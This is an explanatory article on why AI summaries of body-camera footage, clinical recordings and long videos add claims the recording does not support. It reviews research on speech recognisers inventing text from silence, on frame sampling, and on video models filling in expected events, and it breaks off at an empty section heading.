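# Keeping AI summaries of audio and video within what was recorded

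## What a recording can and cannot support

AI systems now write accounts of recorded events, such as draft police reports from body-camera footage, clinical notes from recorded consultations, and summaries of long videos. These systems are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce fluent prose. Where a recording is silent, dark or cut short, they often keep writing and add events that are usually plausible. A statement in a summary is an *unsupported claim* if what it describes cannot be seen or heard in the recording, even if it happens to be true.

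Sensors capture part of an event and store it as a *recording*, the audio and video together. A model then receives some portion of the recording, the *model input*, which may be a set of still frames or only a transcript, and writes a summary. Material is lost at every step, and the later steps can also add material that was never there.

### From the event to the recording

The most basic loss occurs when the camera never runs. According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025), the city's police department (NYPD) could find no footage for 36% of more than 12,000 sampled incidents. In 18% of almost 8,000 instances, officers had started the camera late or stopped it early. Some of the incidents without footage may not have required recording, since the Comptroller also recommended that the department exclude such incidents from future samples.

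The department's court-appointed monitor reports a much better figure. Denerstein (2026), in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices*, found that officers had recorded 96% of audited stops in full in the last quarter of 2025, up from 90% a year earlier. But the audit started from stops that officers had reported, and it leaves out encounters where no one switched on a camera because there is no way to estimate their number.

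A *coverage gap* is a stretch of time, a part of the scene or a sense (sight or sound) that is missing from the recording or the model input. The equipment causes some gaps. NYPD cameras save the 30 or 60 seconds before the officer presses record, but without audio, so the opening of a recording may show two people talking without capturing what they said. CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a City University of New York study, mentions this silent buffer in passing. A camera on an officer's chest also points away from the officer, and a sleeve or another person's body can block the lens while the microphone keeps recording.

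Even good footage can leave a question unanswered. For the same study, research assistants first discarded encounters with incomplete or poor recordings. Retired judges then reviewed the remaining footage alongside the police paperwork, and in 2% of the stops they still lacked the information to decide whether the stop was constitutional.

*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with recorded sound, including wind, sirens, radio traffic, overlapping voices and a microphone that moves with its wearer. Because the microphone sits close to the officer, it often captures the officer's voice more clearly than a civilian's, according to *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025). This imbalance is in the recording before any model processes it, so an account drawn from the audio will tend to give the officer's side of the conversation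 in more detail.

### From the recording to the model's input

*Speech recognition* is software that turns recorded speech into text. In some systems the language model receives only that text, so it cannot check a transcription error against the audio. The usual measure of transcription error is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number spoken.

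Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, tested a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on body-camera videos. In one video, someone says "on North Ammon Road headed south", which Whisper transcribed as "on Am south". One of the six words is wrong and three are missing, an error rate of 67%. The rate averaged 62% over six test videos, and further training on police audio reduced it to 37%. Senthil and Fokoué also report that the rate varied by type of scene, with 38% for routine traffic stops and 79% for complex crashes.

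Larger recognisers have trouble with police audio too. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) tested off-the-shelf automatic speech recognition (ASR) models on Baltimore police radio, which is a different medium from body-camera sound. The best of them, a large version of Whisper, still had an error rate of 48%. The software repeatedly missed "10", "4" and "adam", which are pieces of police codes, so the words most specific to police work were among those it was most likely to miss.

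Word error rate counts dropped, added and substituted words equally, but they affect a summary differently. A dropped word leaves a gap in the transcript, while an added word inserts something nobody said, and nothing marks it as an error for the language model that later summarizes the transcript.

Researchers who work from automatic transcripts can allow for transcription errors. The NYPD Monitor's *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026) covers 1,770 encounters in which officers had documented a request for consent to search. The word "consent" appeared in the automatic transcripts of 12.7% of them. The researchers allowed generously for transcription error and put the share of encounters without the word at 75% or more, rather than concluding that officers in the other 87% never said it.

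Vishnoi and colleagues found that noise removal that made speech clearer to people tended to make the transcript worse when applied before transcription, probably because it also removes acoustic detail that the recogniser uses. They therefore cleaned the audio for telling speakers apart but left it nearly untouched for transcription.

Video loses far more than audio does. *Frame sampling* means giving a model only some of the still images, or frames, that make up a video. Google documents a default of one frame per second for its Gemini models and warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, the model doesn't receive 29 of every 30. AWS's *Multimodal understanding*, the documentation for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, gives the same rate for videos of up to 16 minutes. Nova also resizes every frame to a square of 672 by 672 pixels and ignores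 the soundtrack, so it can't detect a shout on the recording.

Recent Gemini models have a second mode, in which the model itself chooses which parts of the transcript, frames or audio to load. Google reports that this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens (the units in which a model takes in data) on long videos and gives somewhat better answers. It may well be a better way to process a long video, but it makes the model's input depend on the question, so two summaries of the same file can be based on different parts of it.

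### From the input to the summary

A *video language model* is a language model that takes in video frames, and sometimes sound, and responds in text. Researchers call its characteristic failure hallucination. They had already seen it in summaries of written documents, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four AI systems and one written by a journalist. The annotators marked any words that the article did not support and classified them as *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, or *extrinsic* hallucinations, which add material that a reader could not infer from it.

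Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define an *intrinsic error* as one that contradicts the source, and *extrinsic content* as anything the source can neither confirm nor contradict. This distinction is sharper than the one Maynez and colleagues drew, and the two differ on borderline cases. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article did not confirm. Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the pieces came from the article, but by the later definition it looks extrinsic. The later definition is also easier to apply to recordings. If the footage shows a blue car and the summary says it is red, that is an intrinsic error. If the summary adds a passenger whom nobody can see or hear, that is extrinsic content. For video, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distorted or Fabricated?*, separate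 distortion of what the frames show from fabrication of what they do not.

Between 73% and 79% of the AI-written news summaries contained at least one hallucination, mostly extrinsic. Those rates are out of date because the systems were from 2020, but the result for journalists is still relevant. 77% of their summaries also had unsupported content, because they were writing the opening sentence of a news story and naturally included things they knew. A model trained on such examples learns to add things too, and Ji and colleagues identify this mismatch between sources and training summaries as the main way data causes hallucination.

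### True, supported by the recording, supported by the input

One of the AI-written summaries dated the London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. The same sentence named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*, so the year 2016 is factual but not faithful.

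Maynez and colleagues were relaxed about additions of that sort. They held that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still true, though they also found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. For news this seems a reasonable position. Their annotators could check an addition on Wikipedia or with a web search. But nobody can look up whether a particular man slammed a particular door on a Tuesday night, and a model's background knowledge of the matter is only knowledge of what men and doors usually do. The reader of a police report, meanwhile, will take the sentence as something the camera caught. (How much a writer may reasonably infer is a live dispute, above all in medicine.)

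When a model summarizes a written article, it normally reads the same text that a reader can check. With a recording, the reader can play the whole file, but the model may have received only a thirtieth of the frames. So there are three questions to ask of any claim in the summary: whether it is true, whether the recording supports it, and whether the model's input supported it.

### A three-minute example

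In this invented example, an officer's body-worn camera records for three minutes at 30 frames per second, producing 5,400 frames. A video language model receives the soundtrack and one frame per second, or 180 frames. The officer's sleeve covers the lens from 1:10 to 1:35, so 750 recorded frames and about 25 sampled frames show nothing. A door slam is audible at 1:22. The model writes a summary containing eight claims.

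Because the case is invented, it can also include what happened during the dark 25 seconds. The man's sister slammed the door behind him and he ran to the car, but neither fact is on the recording.

| Claim in the summary | Time | True? | Does the recording support it? | Did the model's input support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The officer walked up to a house | 0:05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A man in a grey jacket stood on the porch | 0:20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
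| 3. The officer asked whether he lived there | 0:39 | Yes | Yes, by sound | Yes, by sound |
| 4. The man nodded | 0:41 | Yes | Yes, in 18 frames | No, the nod falls between two sampled frames |
| 5. The man slammed the door | 1:22 | No | No, only the slam is audible | No |
| 6. The man ran to the car | 1:10–1:35 | Yes | No | No |
| 7. The man stood beside a blue car | 1:36 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. A second officer arrived | 2:20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

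Seven of the eight claims are true, the recording supports six, and the model's input supported five. The *unsupported-claim rate* is the share of a summary's claims that the recording does not support, which here is two in eight, or 25%.

Claim 6 is true but still counts against the summary. The footage shows the man on the porch before the gap and beside the car after it, which is good evidence that he got there but no evidence that he ran. Claim 5 takes the sound of the door, which is in the recording, and adds a person. The recording supports claim 4, but the model had no frame showing the nod and guessed, presumably because people often nod when asked a question like that. If he had shaken his head, the model could have received the same 180 frames and written the same sentence.

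Suppose also that at 2:40 the man clearly asks for a lawyer and the summary does not mention it. This is an *omission*, something in the recording that the summary should have reported. It does not change the unsupported-claim rate.

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a *judge*, an AI model that decides whether a claim has support. A judge's *precision* is the share of the claims it flags that are unsupported, and its *recall* is the share of all the unsupported claims that it flags. A judge that gets the same 180 frames and soundtrack and reasons without error will flag claims 4, 5 and 6. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 67% because the full recording does contain the nod. A more lenient judge might take the slam as proof of claim 5 and flag only claim 6. Its precision is then 100%, but its recall is 50% because it misses claim 5, the one false sentence in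 the summary.

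## Speech invented from silence and noise

In many systems, a speech recogniser runs before the language model that writes the summary. Like the language model, it can add material, sometimes writing whole sentences where nobody spoke. Most research on this concerns Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser that had trouble with police audio in the previous section. Whisper is free and still very popular. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of Whisper's large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times those of the nearest open rival.

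### Why the software keeps writing

Whisper processes audio in windows of 30 seconds and pads shorter clips to that length. Its *encoder* converts a window into numbers that represent the sounds. Its *decoder* then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each position *t* it calculates

P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, A),

the probability of every possible next token, given the tokens it has already written and the encoder's output *A*. In the simplest setting it picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until the most probable token is a marker that ends the transcript.

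When speech is clear, *A* largely determines the result. When the only sound is a humming refrigerator, *A* contains almost no information about words, and the calculation comes close to P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), which is how a language model predicts text without audio. If the decoder has begun with "thanks", "for" is likely to come next, and "watching" is likely after that because Whisper learned partly from video subtitles. The decoder should end the transcript before the first word, but Zolkepli argues that the model is worst at this because it was trained to write fluent text.

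Whisper has a safeguard against invented speech. Its decoder also calculates the probability of a special no-speech token, and by default the official software discards the text if that probability exceeds 0.6, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026). But the same decoder produces both the text and the probability used to reject it. According to Zolkepli, some software for running Whisper at scale also omits this check.

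*Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could distinguish speech from noise using the internal values of Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper wrote confident transcripts for both.

Recognisers based on CTC (connectionist temporal classification) are less prone to the problem. CTC gives each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a blank. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) compared a CTC model with Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city noise. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52%. A blank is an ordinary output for a CTC model, which probably explains much of the gap, though the two models also differ in other ways.

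### The first large test

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in the spring of 2023 using interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and tends to leave long pauses in speech, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, days or weeks apart. Invented text tended to change between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more than the person had said, and checked those by hand.

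The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts of it began with something close to that, but one continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with egg wash. The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it, for example because it described violence or made up names, relationships or illnesses. In one transcript, a hesitant sentence about a boy and an umbrella became an account of a killing. The 1.4% is probably an undercount, since the method missed any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

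Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the difference to pauses, since on average 41% of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no detectable voice, against 15% for the control group. The direct evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because segments with inventions were non-vocal for 29% of their length and the others for 26%. In a regression that also accounted for aphasia, age and other traits, longer non-vocal stretches were still linked to more inventions, but so were higher word counts, which means pauses cannot be the whole explanation.

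When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text in only 12 of them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented none on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That inference was weak because they had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, so a rival that failed on different audio would still have invented nothing on these segments.

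### Whisper on audio with no speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. They left out any clip whose labels suggested a voice or music, so any word in a transcript was an invention. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the clips.

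"Thank you" made up about 25% of these inventions, and "thanks for watching" about 10%. Others included "so", "okay" and "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from online videos. The researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

In a smaller test, Whisper invented text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. It usually produced different words when the same sound was cut to a different length, so a reader can learn little from the words about what the microphone picked up.

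Recordings of real events usually mix speech with long stretches without it. To imitate this, Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before or after them. When the added sound lasted 30 seconds, about 45% of the transcripts contained a phrase Whisper is known to invent or a passage that repeated itself.

### Where the problem stands now

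Published rates of invented speech for Whisper depend heavily on what researchers count. On the same set of city noise that Wang and colleagues used, *AURA* (2026) reports 98% for large-v3 before normalising the text and 89% afterwards, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 76% after applying Whisper's own no-speech check. Zolkepli tested 42 clips of plain room tone and found words on 62% of them and some output, even if only a full stop, on all of them.

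Newer recognisers also invent speech. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, tested several on 1,000 clips of noise or of speech too faint to transcribe. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips, and FunASR for 29.3%. A model the researchers trained to estimate signal quality produced text for only 4.5%. Because the researchers chose difficult clips, these rates don't measure how often a user would encounter the fault.

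The same caution applies to *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which selected 3,611 clips of company earnings calls on which seven speech recognisers disagreed. Annotators listened to each clip and marked any words in the transcripts that matched no sound in it. They found invented words in 21% to 44% of clips, depending on the recogniser. The rates for Nvidia's three models were between 30% and 34%, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI's models.

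In an internal test with background noise and silence, OpenAI found that a transcription model it released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer inventions than Whisper v2, though it gave no absolute rate. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) now directs Whisper users to newer models. Some general models that accept audio can also recognise silence. *MECAT* (2025) gave a range of models two silent clips, which is only enough for an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech, while several open models reported some, such as the words "I'm gonna be a daddy".

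Buyers will find little sign of invented speech in the usual rankings of speech recognisers. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites one in which the best recogniser has a word error rate of 2.3%. Ten invented words in a 2,000-word interview would add half a percentage point to that rate, however serious their content.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and send only the speech to the recogniser. Engineers can also delete from the transcript any phrases the recogniser is known to invent, or change the recogniser itself. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared these approaches with Whisper large-v3, using three collections of non-speech sound and a set of clearly read audiobooks.

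| Remedy | Non-speech clips that still produced text | Word error rate on audiobooks | Audiobook clips rejected as silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's default check only | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold (0.5) | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| Phrase list | 44.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Speech detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Model edit on doubtful clips | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
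| Model edit on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

A speech detector is probably the best choice for clear speech, but some recordings include quiet speech that audiobooks don't, such as a mumbled reply from across a room. Xu and colleagues point out that whispered speech resembles noise, and that making a recogniser more sensitive to whispers also makes it more likely to invent words. Speech detectors involve a similar trade-off. If a detector removes a quiet sentence, the model never receives it, and the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing. Detectors also let noise through. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for a popular detector on a set of environmental sounds.

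Phrase lists did much better in the study by Barański and colleagues (2025), who built theirs from a far larger sample and also removed repeated passages. On speech with added noise, their filter reduced the word error rate from 105% to 17%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words may outnumber spoken ones.) A good speech detector reduced it to 8%, and using both reduced it to 6.5%. However, the filter doesn't remove "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because the researchers left it off the list on the grounds that people also say it.

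The model edit in the table changes the decoder's internal state, a vector *h*. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared these vectors for noise clips that triggered text and noise clips that did not, and found a few directions, *B*, that best captured the difference. During transcription they replace *h* with h − α(hBᵀ)B, which removes the part of *h* that lies along those directions, where α sets how much is removed. This raises the no-speech probability, so the default check rejects more noise but also more speech.

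Retraining is the other way to change a model. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the next one, and found that three of the 20 in each decoder layer accounted for most of the invented text. They retrained only those heads on noise paired with empty transcripts. The share of city-noise clips that produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the word error rate on audiobooks rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, the model invented almost no text, but its error rate in transcribing speech rose to 100%.

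Zolkepli doubts that tests on audiobooks can reveal the harm done by such training. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words on only 17% of the room-tone clips. But because it had learned to write less, it also recovered just 41% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 70% for large-v3, and left out the speech in 58% of clips with repeated words. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 both on noise with an empty transcript and on the usual invented phrases spoken aloud. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. However, it became less accurate across 58 languages and still wrote words on 48% of a set of real noise clips on which the original had invented words.

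All these methods either keep a passage or delete it. A transcript can also mark the passage as inaudible, as the annotators of the earnings calls did for 14% of their clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or a human listener. That preserves speech a filter would have deleted, and a later reader can see that something is missing. But it takes the listener's time, and it depends on knowing which passages are uncertain.

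### Confidence scores miss many inventions

Whisper calculates the probability of its tokens, the repetitiveness of the text, and the probability that the audio contains no speech. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, trained a classifier on these three values to find the inventions in the earnings-call clips. Its F1 score, defined as 2PR/(P + R) for precision *P* and recall *R*, was 23.6%. The accuracy figures for their other detectors imply that about 15% of the test clips contained an invention, so flagging every clip would have scored about 27%.

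Bad audio seems to lower the scores for correct words as well as invented ones. A detector that read the decoder's internal states did much better, with an F1 of about 62%, but customers of a closed transcription service do not have access to those states.

### From the transcript into the summary

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, studied how transcription errors carry over into clinical notes. They mixed background noise into 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and gave each transcript to the same language model with the same instructions. In one case, a patient described an ache in the right ankle, and the transcript of the noisy version added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). Unsupported symptoms or medications like these then enter the note.

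The summariser makes no mistake here, because its input is the transcript, and the transcript does contain the sentence about Metformin. In plain text, a sentence that Whisper invented from 20 seconds of ventilation noise looks the same as one the patient spoke. The Metformin error is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the nod was on the recording but missing from the model's input. The film dialogue that once entered a draft police report differs from the Metformin sentence because the microphone did pick it up.

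Many inventions fit their surroundings, which makes them harder to notice than a stray "thanks for watching" in a medical consultation, which a more capable summariser might catch. Jasiński and colleagues found that a language model is poor at spotting inventions from text alone. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a list of Whisper's usual inventions and some worked examples. Its F1 score was 58.7% when it also had the correct transcript for comparison, but only 32.8% without it, not far above the score for flagging everything.

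Asking the summariser to quote its evidence does not solve this either. Jiang and colleagues tested a system that deleted any quotation that did not appear word for word in the transcript, and left important fields blank when no evidence remained. This reduced the number of unsafe notes in heavy noise. But "I take Metformin" is in the transcript word for word, so it would pass. The error can be found only by checking the audio, which may no longer exist. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Researchers Say an AI-Powered Transcription Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024), some 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from the medical software company Nabla, which erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons".

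## Events invented between sampled frames

Speech recognisers invent words mainly where a recording contains no speech. With video, the recording is often complete, but the model receives only some of its frames. A camera may record a shove that falls between two sampled frames. The model must then rely on the frames on either side and what it has learned about similar scenes, and it usually still writes a fluent account.

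### How a brief event drops out

A video language model takes a set of frames, usually at equal intervals. Its *visual encoder* divides each frame into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, lists of numbers that represent what the patches look like. Another component converts these tokens into a form the language model can process alongside the user's request. The language model then writes one token at a time, as Whisper's decoder does, but from the visual tokens and the request instead of sound. Huang and colleagues point out that many systems use encoders built for still images and then merge the results, which discards much of the information about motion.

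If a model sees frames sampled Δ seconds apart, a brief event lasting *d* seconds has a *d*/Δ chance of appearing in at least one of them, or 100% once *d* exceeds Δ. The nod in the earlier example lasted 0.6 seconds, so sampling one frame per second had a 60% chance of catching it. Taking only eight frames from the same three-minute recording, a common setting in research, spaces them 22.5 seconds apart and reduces the chance to under 3%.

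*Caved or Convinced* (2026) uses this arithmetic to test models, shifting a video's timing so that two events either land on sampled frames or fall between them. A model can determine the order only if it has a frame of each event. Otherwise, a careful model would decline to give the order.

Even a frame captured during the event may not be enough, because a still image of a lowered chin doesn't show a nod. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 1,000 questions about brief events, most lasting a second or less. The best model answered 39.6% correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a sample correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, improved from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but did not improve further at 16. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, gained less than two percentage points over the whole range.

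Missing frames explain only part of the failure. For 300 of the questions, two annotators reviewed the frames that the open models received at eight frames per second, and judged them sufficient to answer more than 90%. The models still answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. When Liu and colleagues deleted the frames that showed the decisive event, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so it still answered about one question in six correctly without the evidence. Like the claim about the nod, those answers are supported by the recording but not by the model's input.

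Choosing better frames may help more than adding frames. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a model counted a ball's bounces exactly in 19.5% of videos, and in up to 68.6% when the researchers supplied frames from around every bounce. They could choose those frames because they knew when the bounces happened. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that automatically pick frames relevant to the question, and both captured slightly fewer of the key events than evenly spaced frames did.

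### Expectations about a scene

When the frames don't make clear what happened, or the model fails to use them, it may answer from its expectations instead. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) traces these expectations to training. A model learns from text that people drink coffee, and from captioned pictures that a person next to a bicycle is usually riding it.

Their test has 400 short videos in three groups. In the first, a rare event fills the whole video, such as a car driving along a pedestrian crossing while people stand in the traffic lane. The second mixes common and rare events, as when a woman paddles on a board and then falls in. The third shows ordinary events, but the questions suggest a different common event that does not happen. An event was included in the first two groups only if three annotators agreed that it was uncommon. The researchers asked yes/no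 questions in every group. For the rare events, they also asked for a free description, and GPT-4o compared it with the correct event.

| Model | Rare throughout | Rare and common mixed | Misleading questions | Free descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 92.8% | 100% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.4% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.1% | 70.5% | 71.6% | 6.3% |
| Video-LLaVA | 30.7% | 57.5% | 41.2% | 7.6% |

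The figures are shares of correct answers, and all the models have since been replaced by their developers or overtaken by newer ones. The gap between the last column and the rest probably matters more than any single score. GPT-4o almost always rejected a false event when asked about it, but when it described a video freely, as it would in a summary, it got the rare event right less than half the time. A wrong description may invent a common event or leave out the rare one, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The perfect score on misleading questions is also less impressive than it looks, since a model that always said no would get it too.

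*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent open models on videos of dives, jumps and throws that were cut just before the outcome. When asked to describe what the person did, nine of the ten models added the missing ending in 36% to 67% of their descriptions. The tenth, Tarsier2, did so in only 5.7%, but when asked directly whether the ending happened, it was right about the shortened clips only 30% of the time. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness, so a good score on one kind of test is little evidence of a good score on the other.

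For dives, the researchers also varied where they cut the clip. When it stopped a tenth of the way through, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 80% of the time about whether the diver had entered the water. Its accuracy fell to 6% when the clip stopped halfway and to below 1% when it stopped at 70%. The model erred more often with more footage because the added footage made the splash more predictable without showing it.

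Chen and colleagues then looked at which actions Qwen3-VL-8B was most likely to invent. Its accuracy in rejecting an absent action fell from 57% to 23% as the action became more typical for the object in view. Among typical actions, it was better at rejecting those specific to an object than generic ones such as picking something up or putting it down. The researchers suggest that generic actions fit almost any scene, so a model needs little visual evidence to accept them. This is a problem for written accounts of real events, which often use such verbs.

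### Pressure to tell one story

Expectations can also come from the rest of the video. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *NOAH* that developers train models to produce coherent narratives, and the models then add events to connect scenes and drop events that don't fit the narrative.

To test this, they took 1,000 videos and inserted a clip from a different video into each. The clip was very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the original video and was placed at the start, middle or end, which gave nine versions of every video and 9,000 in all. Each clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video so that frame sampling would not skip it. Models described the edited videos, and a language model compared the descriptions with lists of the events in those videos.

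The main measure is the average share of a description's events that the model invented or misdescribed. This is close to the unsupported-claim rate, although a real event missing from the list could count as invented. Two other measures are the shares of original and inserted events that the description leaves out.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. It invented 9.7% of the events it described and dropped 15.3% of the original events and 19.1% of the inserted ones. GPT-4o's figures were 13.6%, 26.3% and 40.1%. At least one invented event appeared in 44% of Gemini's descriptions and 49% of GPT-4o's. The weakest open model in the study invented about half the events it described. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the open models are all now out of date.

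These totals don't show that storytelling is the cause, because a model may invent events in an unedited video too. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three older models eight frames from an original video, and then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The extra frame raised the share of invented events from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. Most of the inventions occurred without it.

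The evidence that models suppress the foreign clip is weaker. Video-LLaVA left out 80.8% of the inserted events when it described the clip alone and 90.7% when the clip was part of the edited video. But it had eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second, so having fewer frames could explain the increase just as well as a tendency to tell a smooth story.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of frames:

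| Model | Frames | Invented events | Original events dropped | Inserted events dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 8 | 43.1% | 52.9% | 75.5% |
| | 32 | 34.4% | 48.0% | 73.5% |
| | 64 | 36.7% | 46.8% | 75.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 8 | 36.7% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| | 32 | 32.5% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| | 64 | 21.5% | 37.7% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 8 | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| | 32 | 22.4% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

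Models generally invented fewer events when given more frames. But extra frames barely changed how often LLaVA-NeXT-Video ignored the inserted clip, which it did about three times in four even with 64 frames. The pressure to tell a single story seems to explain this better than missing evidence does.

The edited videos are artificial, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, though advertisements and television programmes also cut between unrelated scenes. A body-worn camera records continuously, so the result applies to its footage only by analogy. A model might treat a sudden event that doesn't fit the rest of an encounter the way it treats a clip inserted from another video, but *NOAH* did not test that.

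### Correct details in the wrong event

A model summarising a long video can combine correct details into an event that never happened. For example, a news programme might show the presenter holding up some papers in one item and cover Starbucks in a later one. A summary would be wrong to say that the presenter held up the papers while discussing Starbucks. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic aggregation hallucination, shortened here to "aggregation error".

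The test used 200 videos, averaging 11 minutes, from a collection of videos made up of clearly separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a description of each event, and people corrected it. GPT-4o then made two false versions of each description. One borrowed a detail from another event in the same video, and the other added a detail found nowhere in the video. To get a pair right, a model had to accept the true description and reject the false one.

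If a model falls for borrowed details more often than for wholly foreign ones, the difference is presumably due to mixing up events. With *A*ᵢₙ as the accuracy on pairs with a borrowed detail and *A*ₒᵤₜ as the accuracy on pairs with a foreign one, the researchers define the aggregation ratio as

(*A*ₒᵤₜ − *A*ᵢₙ) / (1 − *A*ᵢₙ).

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.7% with borrowed details and 55.5% with foreign ones. Mixing up events therefore accounts for about 10% of its failures on borrowed details, or (0.555 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), even in videos chosen to provoke such mix-ups. Gemini's overall score may be inflated because Gemini drafted the descriptions.

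For most of the other 15 models, the ratio is hard to interpret. A coin toss for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, and only three of these models did better. GPT-4o got 8.7% right, and its low ratio of 1.0% means only that it failed about equally on both kinds of pair. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the lowest ratio among the larger open models, 0.2%, because two opposite differences nearly cancelled out in the average. It did eight points worse with borrowed visual details than with foreign ones, and eight points better with borrowed statements about the overall situation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

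The trends are more informative. In the four models the researchers examined for this, the aggregation ratio rose with the number of events in a video but had no consistent link to the video's length. Across the open models, it was highest for details that change quickly, such as colours and on-screen text. Using more frames generally improved overall accuracy but raised the ratio in most models. Extra frames supply evidence about each event, but also more details that the model can attach to the wrong event.

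### Comparing the video with a degraded copy

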